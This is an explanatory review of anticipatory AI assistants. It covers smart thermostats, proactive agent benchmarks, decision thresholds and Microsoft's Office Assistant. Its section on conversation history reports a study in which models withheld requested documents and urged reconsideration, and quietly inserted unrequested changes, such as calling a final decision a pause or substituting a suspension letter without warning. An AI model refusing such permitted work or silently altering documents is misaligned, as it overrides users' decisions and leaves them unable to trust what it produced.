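# Anticipatory AI assistants and user choice: evidence from smart homes, assisted living and proactive agents

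## What anticipatory assistants are and what counts as losing a choice

An anticipatory assistant is a computer system that predicts what a person will need and suggests or takes an action before the person asks. Familiar examples are a thermostat that learns when a household gets up and warms the rooms beforehand, and a navigation app that proposes another route before a traffic jam forms. Engineers have been designing such systems for homes, cars and the care of older people since the 1990s, and the personal AI agents that companies launched in 2026 extend the idea to other parts of a person's life.

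All of these systems work from an *inferred need*, which the system attributes to a person based on data rather than on what the person has said. Acting on a correct inference saves the person some trouble, but acting on a wrong one gives them something they didn't want. More awkwardly, a prediction may come true partly because the system has acted on it for so long that the person's preferences have changed to match it.

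### From ubiquitous computing to assisted living

Mark Weiser, who was chief technology officer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, coined the term *ubiquitous computing* in 1988 for a future in which small networked computers, built into everyday objects, would replace the personal computer. Weiser's article *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) described rooms with hundreds of computers, from inch-wide tabs to boards a yard across, which people would use as unconsciously as they read street signs. Little of this needed artificial intelligence. Weiser pointed out that a computer can adapt its behaviour in useful ways just by detecting which room it is in. He also recognised that a room full of linked sensors could serve a surveillance state better than any earlier technology, and he hoped that cryptography, built in from the start, would keep personal data private.

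Weiser and his colleagues worked mainly on devices that display and transmit information, but David Tennenhouse, a former director of the information technology office at DARPA, the US military's research agency, was more interested in devices that act. In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse (2000) estimated that more than eight billion processors would be made that year and that only about 2 per cent would go into computers that people sit down and use. The rest would go into vehicles, robots, appliances and infrastructure. Nobody can attend to thousands of processors one by one, and some, like those in antilock brakes, have to respond faster than a person can. Tennenhouse therefore proposed moving people out of the loop of command and response to "above the loop", where they would supervise and set policy. He acknowledged that questions of delegation, safety and accountability arise "when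 computers are authorized to make decisions on our behalf", but left them outside the article's scope.

*Ambient intelligence* is the European version of the idea. Philips, the electronics company, developed it in internal workshops in 1998, according to Aarts and Encarnação (2006). *Into Ambient Intelligence* describes surroundings that recognise the people in them, adapt to them, learn from their behaviour and possibly act for them. It lists the defining features as embedded electronics, awareness of context, personalisation, adaptation and anticipation. Aarts described anticipation more boldly in the slides for *Ambient Intelligence*, writing that such systems "anticipate your desires without conscious mediation". The European Union made ambient intelligence a leading theme of its information technology research for 2002 to 2006, with a budget of 3.7 billion euros.

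*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) presents stories compiled for the EU's technology advisers. In one, an office worker named Dimitrios has a wearable assistant that answers his calls in an imitation of his voice. It stalls his wife while he drinks his coffee, and rings him only after classing her call as pressing. Dimitrios partly programmed the assistant at the start and meant to update it periodically, but never did. The experts behind the scenarios were enthusiasts, but they insisted that ordinary people should have the "off-switch" within reach, because the technology could easily come to seem like "them controlling us".

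*Ambient assisted living* applies the same kind of equipment to the homes of older and disabled people, to help them live independently. *Exploring Older Adults' Perspectives on Digital Home Care Interventions and Home Modifications* (2024) defines it as a range of methods, products and services that support everyday life unobtrusively and according to the situation. Public money shaped this field too. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 742/2008/EC* (2008), the European Community committed up to 150 million euros to a joint research programme, with at least as much to come from twenty member states and Israel, Norway and Switzerland. Europe was ageing, and the legislators hoped that technology would improve older people's lives, hold down costs and open a market.

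### Reactive, proactive and autonomous

Weiser's article follows a woman called Sal through her day. Just before she wakes, her alarm clock detects her restless rolling and quietly asks, "Coffee?" The clock recognises only "yes" and "no". She mumbles "Yes", and a few minutes later she wakes to the smell of coffee.

Sal's clock is *proactive* because it makes a suggestion unasked but leaves the action to her. A *reactive* clock would wait for her to ask for coffee. An *autonomous* clock would detect her rolling and brew the coffee without asking her. This classification comes from *Exploring User Expectations of Proactive AI Systems* (Meurisch, Müller and colleagues, 2020). *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) applies it to current products, with voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa counted as reactive and self-driving cars as autonomous.

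The practical difference is the *default*, which is what happens if the user does nothing. If Sal sleeps through the proactive clock's question, she gets no coffee. The autonomous clock makes a full pot unless she wakes up and intervenes. Both clocks can use the same sensor, prediction and coffee machine, and differ only in which outcome requires effort from Sal.

These labels fit particular actions better than whole devices. A single thermostat may wait for instructions about holidays, suggest a lower temperature at night, and turn itself down without asking when the house is empty. Writers also disagree about what the words mean. Many of the systems that Tennenhouse called proactive would count as autonomous here, since people only supervise them. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026), Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues complain that researchers use "proactive" both for simple reminders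 and for systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them. Research on conversational agents has the same problem, according to *What counts as proactive?* (2026). "Smart" is used even more loosely. Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang observed in *From Today's Augmented Houses to Tomorrow's Smart Homes* (2014) that many people apply it to a home whose devices they can switch on and off remotely, with no automation at all. A finding that people like or dislike "proactive" assistants therefore means little without knowing what the assistants did.

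It also matters what the anticipation is based on. Ghosh and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, distinguish anticipation based on preferences the user has stated from anticipation based on data the system gathers by itself, such as movement or eye gaze. If Sal had told the clock on Sunday that she wanted coffee at seven on weekdays, she would know why the machine was running on Monday. If the clock relies on her rolling in bed, she may not know why, because people are often unaware of the patterns in their own behaviour.

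### The loop

Tennenhouse noticed a complication that separates these systems from ordinary software: their actuators change the environment that their sensors measure. Suppose that Sal's clock is autonomous and also learns. It then runs through a cycle of six steps every morning:

1. *Sense.* A sensor in the mattress records movement. Real monitoring systems rely on similarly modest signals; *Routine-Deviation Detection in Smart-Home Sensor Networks Using GRU Prediction* (2026) lists motion, contact and door sensors.
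2. *Infer.* Software compares the movement with earlier mornings and estimates how likely it is that Sal will want coffee.
3. *Decide.* A rule turns that estimate into a course of action: brew, ask, or stay silent.
4. *Act.* The machine runs, or the clock speaks.
5. *Be corrected.* Sal drinks the coffee, pours it away, or pulls out the plug. Cancelling or reversing what the system did is an *override*.
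6. *Learn again.* The software adjusts its estimate for the following morning.

An unwanted cup of coffee can come from a failure at almost any of these steps. The sensor may have detected the cat. The estimate may be based on weekdays and be wrong on a Sunday. Or the estimate may be sound but the rule's threshold too low, so that the machine brews whenever the chance that Sal wants coffee reaches 40 per cent. Sal sees the same cup each time, and pouring it away gives the software very little information about which step to change.

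Sal is also learning. *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (Brey, 2006), a philosophical paper on whether such surroundings leave people free, suggests that people may put time and energy into understanding smart objects in order to outsmart them. Sal might lie very still to fool the clock, or she might start drinking coffee because it is there. Suppose she wanted coffee on six mornings out of ten before she had the clock, and a year later she drinks it on nine. The system would appear from the log to have become very good at its job, but the log would look the same whether the predictions had improved, Sal's tastes had changed, or she drank the coffee to avoid wasting it.

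### What anticipation is good for

The first argument for building such systems is that they save effort. Brey is wary of the technology but describes several ways it can increase a person's control. It can make objects respond to smaller actions, so that a stereo, for example, starts at a snap of the fingers. It can provide personal and timely information. It can also do what people want without their having to act, which spares them routine work. Brey notes the paradox that people are supposed to gain control by handing it over, but this doesn't defeat the argument. Tennenhouse in effect replies that a person who had to approve every exchange among hundreds of devices would have no attention left for anything that mattered.

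A stronger argument is that people sometimes cannot or will not voice a need in time. Brey quotes a scenario in which a car detects an infant seat on the passenger side and disables the airbag, which could otherwise kill the child in a crash. A tired parent might forget to do this, and a reactive system would not help a parent who forgot. Someone who falls at home may likewise be unable to ask for help. *Opportunities to Digitally Enable Falls Prevention in Older Adults* (2025) describes sensors that detect a change in movement suggestive of a fall and alert a relative or caregiver, and lights that turn on automatically to guide someone at night.

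Anticipation can also increase what a person can do. *Empowering People with Disabilities in Smart Homes Using Predictive Informing* (2025) lists cooking, cleaning and moving safely around the home among the everyday activities that a smart home can support for disabled residents. Without an automatic light, someone who cannot reach the switch may have to stay in the dark or wait for another person to come. A fair account of what a system takes away therefore has to start from what its user could manage without it. How well such equipment works in practice is a separate question that needs evidence from people's homes.

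Saving people effort can also have drawbacks. In their review, Mennicken and colleagues found that people worry about smart homes making them lazy, and they cite a proposal that home technology should demand effort to keep life mentally and physically challenging as people age. They also wanted homes to handle "irrational" exceptions to residents' chosen way of life, which is hard for software trained on routine.

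### Fewer options, less authority, less authorship

*User agency* is a person's power to decide what is done on their behalf and to change it. It is close to what philosophers call autonomy, which Brey describes as the ability to construct one's own goals and values, make one's own decisions and act on them. A system could reduce a person's options, their authority over which option it takes, or their role in forming the wants that guide the choice. Complaints about the "erosion of choice" tend to treat these losses as one, but each can happen without the others and needs its own kind of evidence.

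The loss of options is the easiest to see. Brey mentions the possibility of a car whose door won't open when the driver has stopped in a no-parking zone. The driver knows what she wants and has decided to do it, but the car prevents her. Sal's clock narrows her options more mildly. She cannot answer "tea" or "in ten minutes", but she still owns a kettle, so the restriction lasts only until she gets out of bed. The loss would be more serious if the old way of doing something disappeared, for instance if a landlord replaced a dial on the wall with a system that tenants could not adjust. To show a loss of this kind, a researcher would list what people could do before and after the system arrived, including on days when the network is down, and how long each thing took them.

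A person can lose authority over a choice even when every option remains open. In another part of the scenario that Brey quotes, a refrigerator tracks a family's consumption, draws up a shopping list, gets prices from five supermarkets and sends the order to the cheapest. When the mother arrives, the cart is already full. She can still buy anything in the shop, and adds three items on impulse, but the refrigerator's order has determined most of what the family will eat. She may be delighted with this, and she has not necessarily lost authority, since delegating a decision is a way of using it. A *standing permission*, which approves a whole class of future actions, can be sensible. She loses authority when she does not know what the refrigerator is ordering, cannot easily stop it, or finds that it returns to its old pattern a week after she corrects it.

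Evidence about authority would have to include who started each action, whether the person could stop it before it took effect, how hard it was to override, and whether the correction lasted. A low rate of overrides proves little by itself, because it could equally mean that people are content, don't know what the system did, or are tired of correcting it. A better test would be to show people a list of what the system did last month and ask which actions they would have stopped.

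Authorship concerns where a person's wants come from. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. Behaviour is only a rough guide to preferences, since people often take what is nearest. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system meant to serve those wants. Brey imagines a bathroom mirror that tells a man called George that he looks tired, blames overwork, and recommends eight days in Hawaii for $900, provided that he approves within ten minutes. George still has all his options, and only he can approve the trip, but the mirror has supplied the diagnosis, the remedy and the deadline. If he goes, his profile will record the purchase as evidence of what he likes.

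A single booking cannot show whether that is a preference shift. A researcher would need to know what George wanted before the mirror arrived, how his wants then changed compared with those of similar people who had no mirror (ideally with mirrors assigned at random), and whether the difference lasted after the mirror was removed. Even a clear shift need not be a loss, because friends, novels and bad weather also change what people want, and George's wishes can still be his own when something has influenced them. A plausible further test is to tell him how the wish came about and ask whether he still stands by it, though the mirror may have influenced that answer too.

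## How a system infers a need from behaviour

Sal's clock infers from movement in a mattress that Sal wants coffee. That inference takes several steps, and each rests on an assumption that the clock's sensor cannot check.

### From a signal to a need

The steps are easiest to follow in ProAgent (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a research system for smart glasses and a phone, because it writes out its intermediate conclusions. In the paper's example, ProAgent starts with *data*: the phone's location, motion-sensor readings, sound and camera images. Software uses these to identify an *activity*, which here is looking at headphones in a shop. A language model then infers a possible *goal*, such as buying a pair. From the goal it derives a *need*, such as a comparison of online prices, which ProAgent can look up and display.

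Inferring an activity from sensor data assumes that the sensors have captured what matters. Blurred or blocked images caused ProAgent both to offer unwanted help and to miss moments when help was needed.

Inferring a goal from an activity assumes that people do things for the usual reasons, but someone looking at headphones may just be waiting for a friend. As a partial safeguard, ProAgent compares successive camera frames and offers help only if the view stays fairly steady, on the theory that people keep looking at what interests them. When the researchers removed this check, along with a filter against repeated messages, the number of reminders nearly doubled.

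A system can infer a person's goal correctly and still be wrong about what help they want. ProAgent correctly inferred that people were shopping and offered price comparisons, but some of the people who tried these found them promotional or preferred to check prices themselves.

Assistants that monitor a phone's screen work in a similar way. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists a screen event, a stream of sensor readings, a past preference and a stalled task as places where a need may show up. An assistant may have to infer one intention from several actions. *Act2Intention* (2026), a dataset for training phone assistants, covers more than 700,000 actions in 52 apps and 72,511 intentions, or roughly ten actions per intention.

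Systems that learn over time also assume that repeated behaviour reveals a lasting preference. This assumption fails if people acted out of necessity or for somebody else's sake, or if they have since changed their minds. A thermostat is a good place to test it because the data are just a temperature and the time somebody chose it.

### The Nest thermostat

The Nest thermostat went on sale in the United States in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Two of its features inferred needs. *Auto-Schedule* recorded the temperature changes people made, produced a heating and cooling schedule after about a week, and kept adapting it as they made more changes. *Auto-Away* used a motion sensor in the wall unit. After about two hours without movement, it treated the house as empty and switched to a temperature the owner had chosen for absences.

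When a user turns the dial, Auto-Schedule infers a preference for that temperature at that hour, more or less without inferring the activity or goal behind it. *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), Nest Labs' white paper on a redesigned version, explains that the software treats every interaction as information about what the user prefers at that time of the week, and a lack of interaction as satisfaction.

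The Nest began with a blank schedule and avoided temperatures that the customer hadn't selected, because the alternatives had worked poorly. In early trials, the company tried to save energy by turning the temperature down to levels that users had never set, and they were unhappy with the result. It also tried giving them a ready-made schedule, but they over-adjusted it and wasted more energy than if they had started with none.

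In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman studied how the first version worked in people's homes. Between February and September 2012 they interviewed 23 people from 19 households in eight US states, for about 45 minutes at a time. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, noting comings and goings, changes to the thermostat and reactions to it. These people also sent in weekly screenshots of the schedule. The participants were not typical, since they tended to be affluent, technically skilled and keen on new technology, and 18 of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat were men.

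One man told the researchers in February that his Nest thermostat worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter, who dislikes hot weather, had come to visit, and the family had turned the temperature down for her. The Nest learned the lower setting as part of the daily routine. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said. The thermostat had accurately recorded what temperature was chosen and when, but it had no data showing that the change was for his daughter.

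Another participant spent his first week adjusting the temperature constantly because it was fun. The Nest learned from all these changes and produced a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, this time making no more than about three changes a day. In effect, he had learned to behave in a way the software could use. Others complained that the Nest was too slow to follow their instructions. One called it "arrogant" for moving off 75°F (24°C) on an evening when the household had deliberately chosen that temperature. In both cases, the Nest had no information about how long people meant a setting to last.

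Auto-Away also made mistakes in both directions. One afternoon, a man working at home noticed that the room had reached about 80°F (27°C) because the Nest had treated the house as empty. He switched the feature off, but was so unsure whether this had worked that he walked past the sensor every hour for six hours. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted disabling Auto-Away, but didn't trust it enough to turn it back on. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away at some point failed to start when everyone was out, which wasted energy.

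Most participants were nevertheless satisfied with the Nest. They liked its looks, its clear display, the phone and web controls, and the history of when the heating and cooling had run. One woman, who used to wear a sweatshirt indoors in summer because her old thermostat was too confusing to adjust, now changed the setting instead. Another participant saw from the history that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day, so he raised the temperature by one degree and cut the running time to six or seven hours. These benefits came mostly from making the thermostat easier to control by hand.

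Yang and Newman list nine participants who thought that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, many of them people with regular habits, and eight who thought that it learned badly. Even the satisfied participants sometimes had to correct the schedule. The study shows how these errors arise, but its sample is too small and self-selected to show how common they are. The sample may also be unrepresentative in both directions, because enthusiasts adjust their settings more than other people, which gives the software messier data, but are also better at correcting the results.

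### Rare needs and false alarms

Part of Auto-Away's difficulty is that homes differ in their *base rate*, which is how often the house is empty to begin with. Two hours without movement usually mean that nobody is in if the resident commutes, but they may well mean that the resident is working if he has a desk at home out of the sensor's range.

Base rates matter most when needs are rare. Suppose that an assistant checks 1,000 moments in someone's life, that the person needs help at 5 per cent of them, and that the assistant's detector is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not there is a need. It will catch 45 of the 50 real needs. It will also raise a false alarm at 10 per cent of the other 950 moments, which makes 95. Only 45 of its 140 alerts are correct:

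P(need | alert) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

About two out of three alerts from a detector that is "90 per cent accurate" are therefore false. Detecting every real need would raise the share of correct alerts to only 34 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent.

Test sets can hide this problem by including too many situations that call for a suggestion. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) evaluates agents that operate app screens and draw on the user's past experience. A suggestion is appropriate in 68 per cent of its 315 test situations, so a rule that always makes one scores 81.1 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure that combines the share of needs caught with the share of suggestions that are right. Several of the tested methods did little better than this rule, and made suggestions in 90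 to 100 per cent of the situations that called for none. Another method, ExpActivator, was more selective. With one underlying model, it caught 80 per cent of the needs, made suggestions in 36 per cent of the situations that called for none, and was right in 83 per cent of its suggestions. If only 5 per cent of situations in daily life called for a suggestion, the same error rates would mean that about one suggestion in ten was right.

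### Agents built on language models

Language models have much richer data to work from than a thermostat does. To test ProAgent, 20 student and postdoctoral volunteers, with an average age of 24, recorded 92 hours of their daily lives in five cities. They then watched the recordings and marked when they would have wanted help, and what kind. Later they rated the help that ProAgent generated from recorded situations. About 85 per cent were positive about the experience and willing to use the system, and 75 per cent found the content useful. These results are encouraging, but people might rate the suggestions differently after living with them for a month.

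ProAgent's mistakes are subtler than the Nest's. It offered price comparisons on cheap everyday goods to someone who wanted them only for expensive ones, and bus times at stops the wearer rarely used. Yang and colleagues also point out that some offers counted as false alarms may not have been mistakes. A participant might not mark a long spell of sitting as a moment for help, yet find a reminder to get up acceptable when it appears. In such cases, it is hard to say whether the need existed before the offer.

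*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human user with a language model that plays a person using a phone, with goals the assistant doesn't know. The assistant watches the person's actions and notifications and proposes something useful. For example, if a roommate texts that the soap has run out while the user has a half-finished shopping list, the assistant might offer to add soap. The benchmark has 143 tasks, and in April 2026 the two best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each succeeded about 42 per cent of the time. Both were also inconsistent. Claude, for example, succeeded at least once in four attempts on 61 per cent of the tasks, but all four times on only 18 per cent. The simulated user accepted 78 per cent of Claude's proposals, so guessing what the user wanted was only part of the difficulty.

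Models have improved since then, and two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 are more current. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could find and complete 120 pieces of work in a simulated company without being assigned them. Scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. The weakest models mostly failed to find the work, while the strongest mostly found it but made mistakes carrying it out. However, the employees' emails, chats and documents already contained the requests. Finding an email that asks for a report by Friday is easier than inferring a need nobody has stated.

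In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had twenty annotators judge 8,000 responses by ten models to everyday scenarios in which nobody asks for help. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 73 per cent of the time. Of all the rejected responses, 61 per cent came too early or went too far. An agent can infer a need correctly and still respond in the wrong way. For example, a calendar that shows a trip and a database that shows missing supplies may justify a reminder but not a purchase.

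In all these benchmarks, the designers invent the needs and plant the evidence for them. HALO's reviewers check that each scenario contains grounds for the right decision, and AutoBuddy's software checks that every request states what its correct answer depends on. This is a sensible way to build a fair test, but it excludes cases like that of the pregnant visitor, where the deciding fact is not in the data.

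### When the past outweighs the present

A language model can also take in far more of a person's history than a thermostat, which creates its own problem. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Wei Yang (2026) had six models each hold ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. In some conversations the executive stood by the decision, in others he wavered, and in others he came to regret it. He then asked, without explaining the change, for a document that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an email offering Alex the job back.

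Across 270 runs, the models produced a usable document 197 times. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4. In its other runs, it usually withheld the document and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When five of the models received the same requests with no conversation beforehand, they fulfilled all 130, so the conversation history accounted for the difference. Of the 197 documents, 71 contained changes that the executive hadn't requested, often apologies or conciliatory phrases.

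A good human assistant might ask an executive why he has reversed a personnel decision, but quietly changing the document is harder to defend. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the models wrote that the stock-market listing was only paused or delayed.

A further experiment tested what people do with such a document. The 360 participants, working with a scripted assistant, decided to withdraw from a fictional investment and asked for a letter cancelling it. When the assistant complied, 88 per cent sent the cancellation. The assistant gave another 60 participants a letter that only suspended the investment, without warning them. Forty-five of them sent it, and seven sent a cancellation. Afterwards, 11 of the 45 still said they wanted to cancel. On average, this group rated the assistant as no more inclined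 to change their minds than one that had complied.

The result has limits. Many participants were not firmly decided, since 43 per cent of those with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring suspension. No real money was at stake, and the models' history came from a single long conversation, not months of stored memories. Even so, the models treated a new decision as an exception, which is the opposite of the Nest thermostat's error of treating an exception as a new routine. In both cases the record showed that someone had departed from a pattern, but not whether the pattern had changed.

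### What better models can fix

Some of the Nest's errors were simply bad engineering. Better software can smooth out a week of playing with the dial, and more sensors can detect someone sitting at a desk. The redesigned Auto-Schedule was already an improvement by the company's own measures. In a six-week trial, its users adjusted the temperature 8 per cent less often than users of the old version and edited their schedules 31 per cent less often. (Their opinions are weaker evidence: 36 per cent of the people who unknowingly still had the old version said that they preferred the new one.)

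Better models can also make a better first guess about a new user. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on the simulated daily lives of 1,000 invented people, then let it adapt to each real user. In a study with 34 participants, satisfaction and trust rose as it adapted. At first, though, such an assistant's guesses rest on the assumption that its user resembles the simulated people.

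More intelligence does not help when the data fit two explanations equally well. Suppose that a family turns the temperature down, either for a guest or because they now prefer a cooler house. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the change are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

P(change | guest) / P(change | new preference)

If a guest and a new preference would lead to the same turn of the dial, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the turn doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. A better model may account for visits being more common than lasting changes of taste, and so be right more often across thousands of homes, but it still can't determine from that turn which explanation is correct in any one home.

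Yang and Newman concluded that more data and better models could not close this gap, because some preferences change, some routines are unstable, and some events are too rare to form a pattern. That now seems too pessimistic when the data include people's own explanations. A language model with access to the family's messages might find that the daughter is pregnant, hates the heat and leaves on Sunday, and could then treat the cooler setting as temporary. But the family would have to let an assistant read their messages to run the air conditioning, and many reasons are never written down.

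The simplest way for a system to learn why someone turned the dial is for that person to tell it, and Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark a change as an exception. They cautioned that people may not know when they make a change whether it is an exception. This caution applies to any system that relies on users to explain their actions.

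## How a system decides whether to act, ask or wait

If Sal's clock infers a 70 per cent chance that she wants coffee, its designers still have to decide whether it should brew a pot, ask her or stay silent. Eric Horvitz proposed a rule for such choices in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), and researchers still build on it. He tried it out at Microsoft in LookOut, a program that ran on top of the company's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want an appointment. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft entry.

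### The action threshold

The rule starts from four possible outcomes, since the user either has the need or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Each outcome gets a *utility*, which is a number for how good it is for the user. For Sal, the numbers might be these:

| | Sal wants coffee | Sal doesn't want coffee |
|---|---|---|
| The clock brews | 1 | 0 |
| The clock does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

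Waking up to coffee is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if she doesn't. Waking up without coffee is worth 1 if she doesn't want it and 0.4 if she does, because she can still make it herself.

The clock has no way of knowing which column applies, so the rule weights each utility by its probability. If p is the probability that Sal wants coffee, the expected utilities are:

- Brew: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
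- Do nothing: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p

Acting and not acting have the same expected value when p = 1 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.625. This is the *action threshold*, the probability of a need above which acting has the higher expected value. The clock should brew coffee at a probability of 70 per cent but not at 60 per cent, even though Sal would still probably want it.

For any four utilities, the threshold can be written as:

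p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here the harm is what the user loses when the system acts without a need (1 − 0 = 1 for Sal), and the benefit is what they gain when it acts on a real need (1 − 0.4 = 0.6). Both vary with circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. The threshold falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed need matters more, and when the screen is bigger, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of what they were looking at.

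The rule also depends on an accurate probability. LookOut's classifier learned from about 1,000 messages, half of which were relevant to a calendar. That share is probably much higher than in a real inbox, so its estimates may have crossed the threshold too often. LookOut could partly correct for this because it kept learning from which messages led its user to open the calendar.

### Asking first

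Suppose the clock can also ask. A question is worth 0.85 when Sal wants coffee, because she gets it after a small nuisance. It is worth 0.8 when she doesn't, because the clock has disturbed her for nothing but hasn't wasted a pot. The expected utility of asking is then 0.85p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 0.05p, which hardly changes with p. The clock should now do nothing when p is below 0.2 / 0.65, or about 0.31, brew when p is above 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.84, and ask when p is in between.

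| Probability that Sal wants coffee | Do nothing | Ask | Brew | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.20 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.70 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Brew |

The old threshold of 0.625 no longer matters because asking is worth 0.83 at that probability, while brewing and doing nothing are each worth 0.625. A clock that would have brewed at 70 per cent now asks.

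This result depends heavily on the question being cheap. If Sal hates being spoken to before she is awake, and each question costs her a further 0.2, asking is the best choice only when p lies between about 0.62 and 0.63, which is practically never. (How people actually react to being asked is a matter for the next section.)

A question is also worth asking only if the answer could change what the system does. *Proactive Service Agents* defines the pure information value of a question as the expected improvement in later decisions, minus a penalty for asking. If the answer can't change those decisions, only the penalty is left. The survey also assigns a value to waiting, because a silent system can keep observing and act later. The arithmetic above ignores this value, so a designer who used it at every moment of the morning would probably build a clock that acts too early, when Sal may get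 up and walk to the kettle in ten minutes anyway.

LookOut also handled uncertainty by doing less. If a message mentioned a meeting "next week" without naming a day, LookOut displayed that week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred a smaller step that was right to a complete one that the user might have to undo.

### Whose utilities?

The rule takes the utilities as given, so its output depends on who supplies them. Suppose the clock's maker thinks an unwanted pot matters little because Sal can pour it away, and gives that outcome a utility of 0.6 where she would give it 0. The threshold drops from 0.625 to 0.4. The clock will then brew coffee on some mornings when Sal probably doesn't want it, even though its calculations are correct.

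LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that setting a threshold directly still implies a judgement about utilities. A designer who chooses a threshold of 80 per cent because it sounds safe has in effect decided, for every user, that a needless action does four times as much harm as a needed one does good.

The table for Sal also leaves out who made the decision. Her utilities depend only on whether she wants coffee and whether she gets it. But suppose she minds having the clock decide for her, even when it decides correctly, and this lowers the utility of brewing by 0.3. Brewing then has a utility of 0.7 when she wants coffee and −0.3 when she doesn't. (Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but only the differences between them affect the threshold.) If the clock can only brew or do nothing, the new threshold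 is where p − 0.3 = 1 − 0.6p, which is about 0.81.

If the penalty for deciding for Sal is 0.6, brewing is worth only 0.4 even at 100% certainty that she wants coffee, the same as doing nothing. At that penalty or above, no degree of certainty justifies brewing. If the clock can also ask, it should never brew without asking when the penalty is above 0.15, because asking is worth 0.85 when Sal is sure to say yes.

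By contrast, a heavier penalty for mistakes raises the threshold for acting but always leaves it below 1. If an unwanted pot did ten times as much harm, the threshold would rise to about 0.94, and a good enough predictor could still pass it. Better prediction can therefore address the complaint that a system is often wrong. It doesn't reduce any harm people experience when the system is right, so two engineers could agree on how accurate the clock is and still disagree about whether it should brew.

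The figure of 0.3 is invented. The true figure is probably close to zero for a hallway light and large for a message sent in someone's name. It may be negative for a person who finds decisions tiring, and at −0.3 the threshold falls to about 0.44. Sal may drink every cup of coffee and still resent the clock, so the system cannot infer the figure from her coffee drinking.

There is also a case for not weighing a person's authority against the benefits of acting, since a large enough benefit could always outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* instead makes permission a limit on which actions the system may consider. Only a verified act of consent can change that limit, so behaviour that merely suggests willingness is not enough. If the system doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask for it but may not act. This seems right for spending someone's money, but it helps less with the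 many small actions that a person has permitted but would rather not have every day. For those, weighing the person's authority against the benefits is still useful.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Before LookOut, Horvitz had worked on a larger attempt to anticipate computer users' needs. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes research that Microsoft began in 1993 and which led to the Office Assistant, the animated character better known as Clippy.

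The researchers started with a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the automated system. Participants worked on tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice, which the participants believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but it was hard and they were usually unsure.

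Bad advice sidetracked participants, who took it seriously and began experimenting with whatever features it mentioned. When the experts saw them using those features, they concluded that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts became more cautious, broke their advice into small steps, and began it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x".

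The Excel prototype, which the team first demonstrated to the Office division in January 1994, reflected some of this caution. It monitored signs of trouble such as searching through menus, undoing an action or suddenly pausing. From these it calculated probabilities for about 40 problems the user might have, and a separate probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. It offered help unasked only when this separate probability passed a threshold chosen by the user. *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's history of the work, describes the control as a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The offer appeared in a small window that didn't interrupt typing. If the user ignored it, the window disappeared with a brief apology, and the prototype did not offer the same help again until the most likely topics had changed.

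The Office Assistant went on sale in January 1997 as part of Office 97. It covered far more possible goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but its reasoning was shallower. It considered only a few recent actions, kept no lasting record of the user's skill, and ignored what the user had just been doing when it analysed typed questions. Microsoft also left out the part that estimated whether the person wanted help. The probabilistic software worked only when somebody asked for assistance, and simple rules controlled when the character volunteered a tip. Horvitz recalls that the researchers feared this would distract people.

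The most notorious rule applied when someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return. The Assistant then showed a message saying that they seemed to be writing a letter and offering help. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this "the mistake" in his online memoir *Hardcore Software*. Accepting the offer opened a complicated tool with options that people mostly didn't use.

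Like ProAgent with its price comparisons, the Assistant was probably right about the goal, but people writing a letter don't necessarily need help. Even someone who could use a little help would benefit only slightly. If doing nothing is worth 0.9 to that person, rather than 0.4 as in Sal's case, the threshold rises from 0.625 to 0.91.

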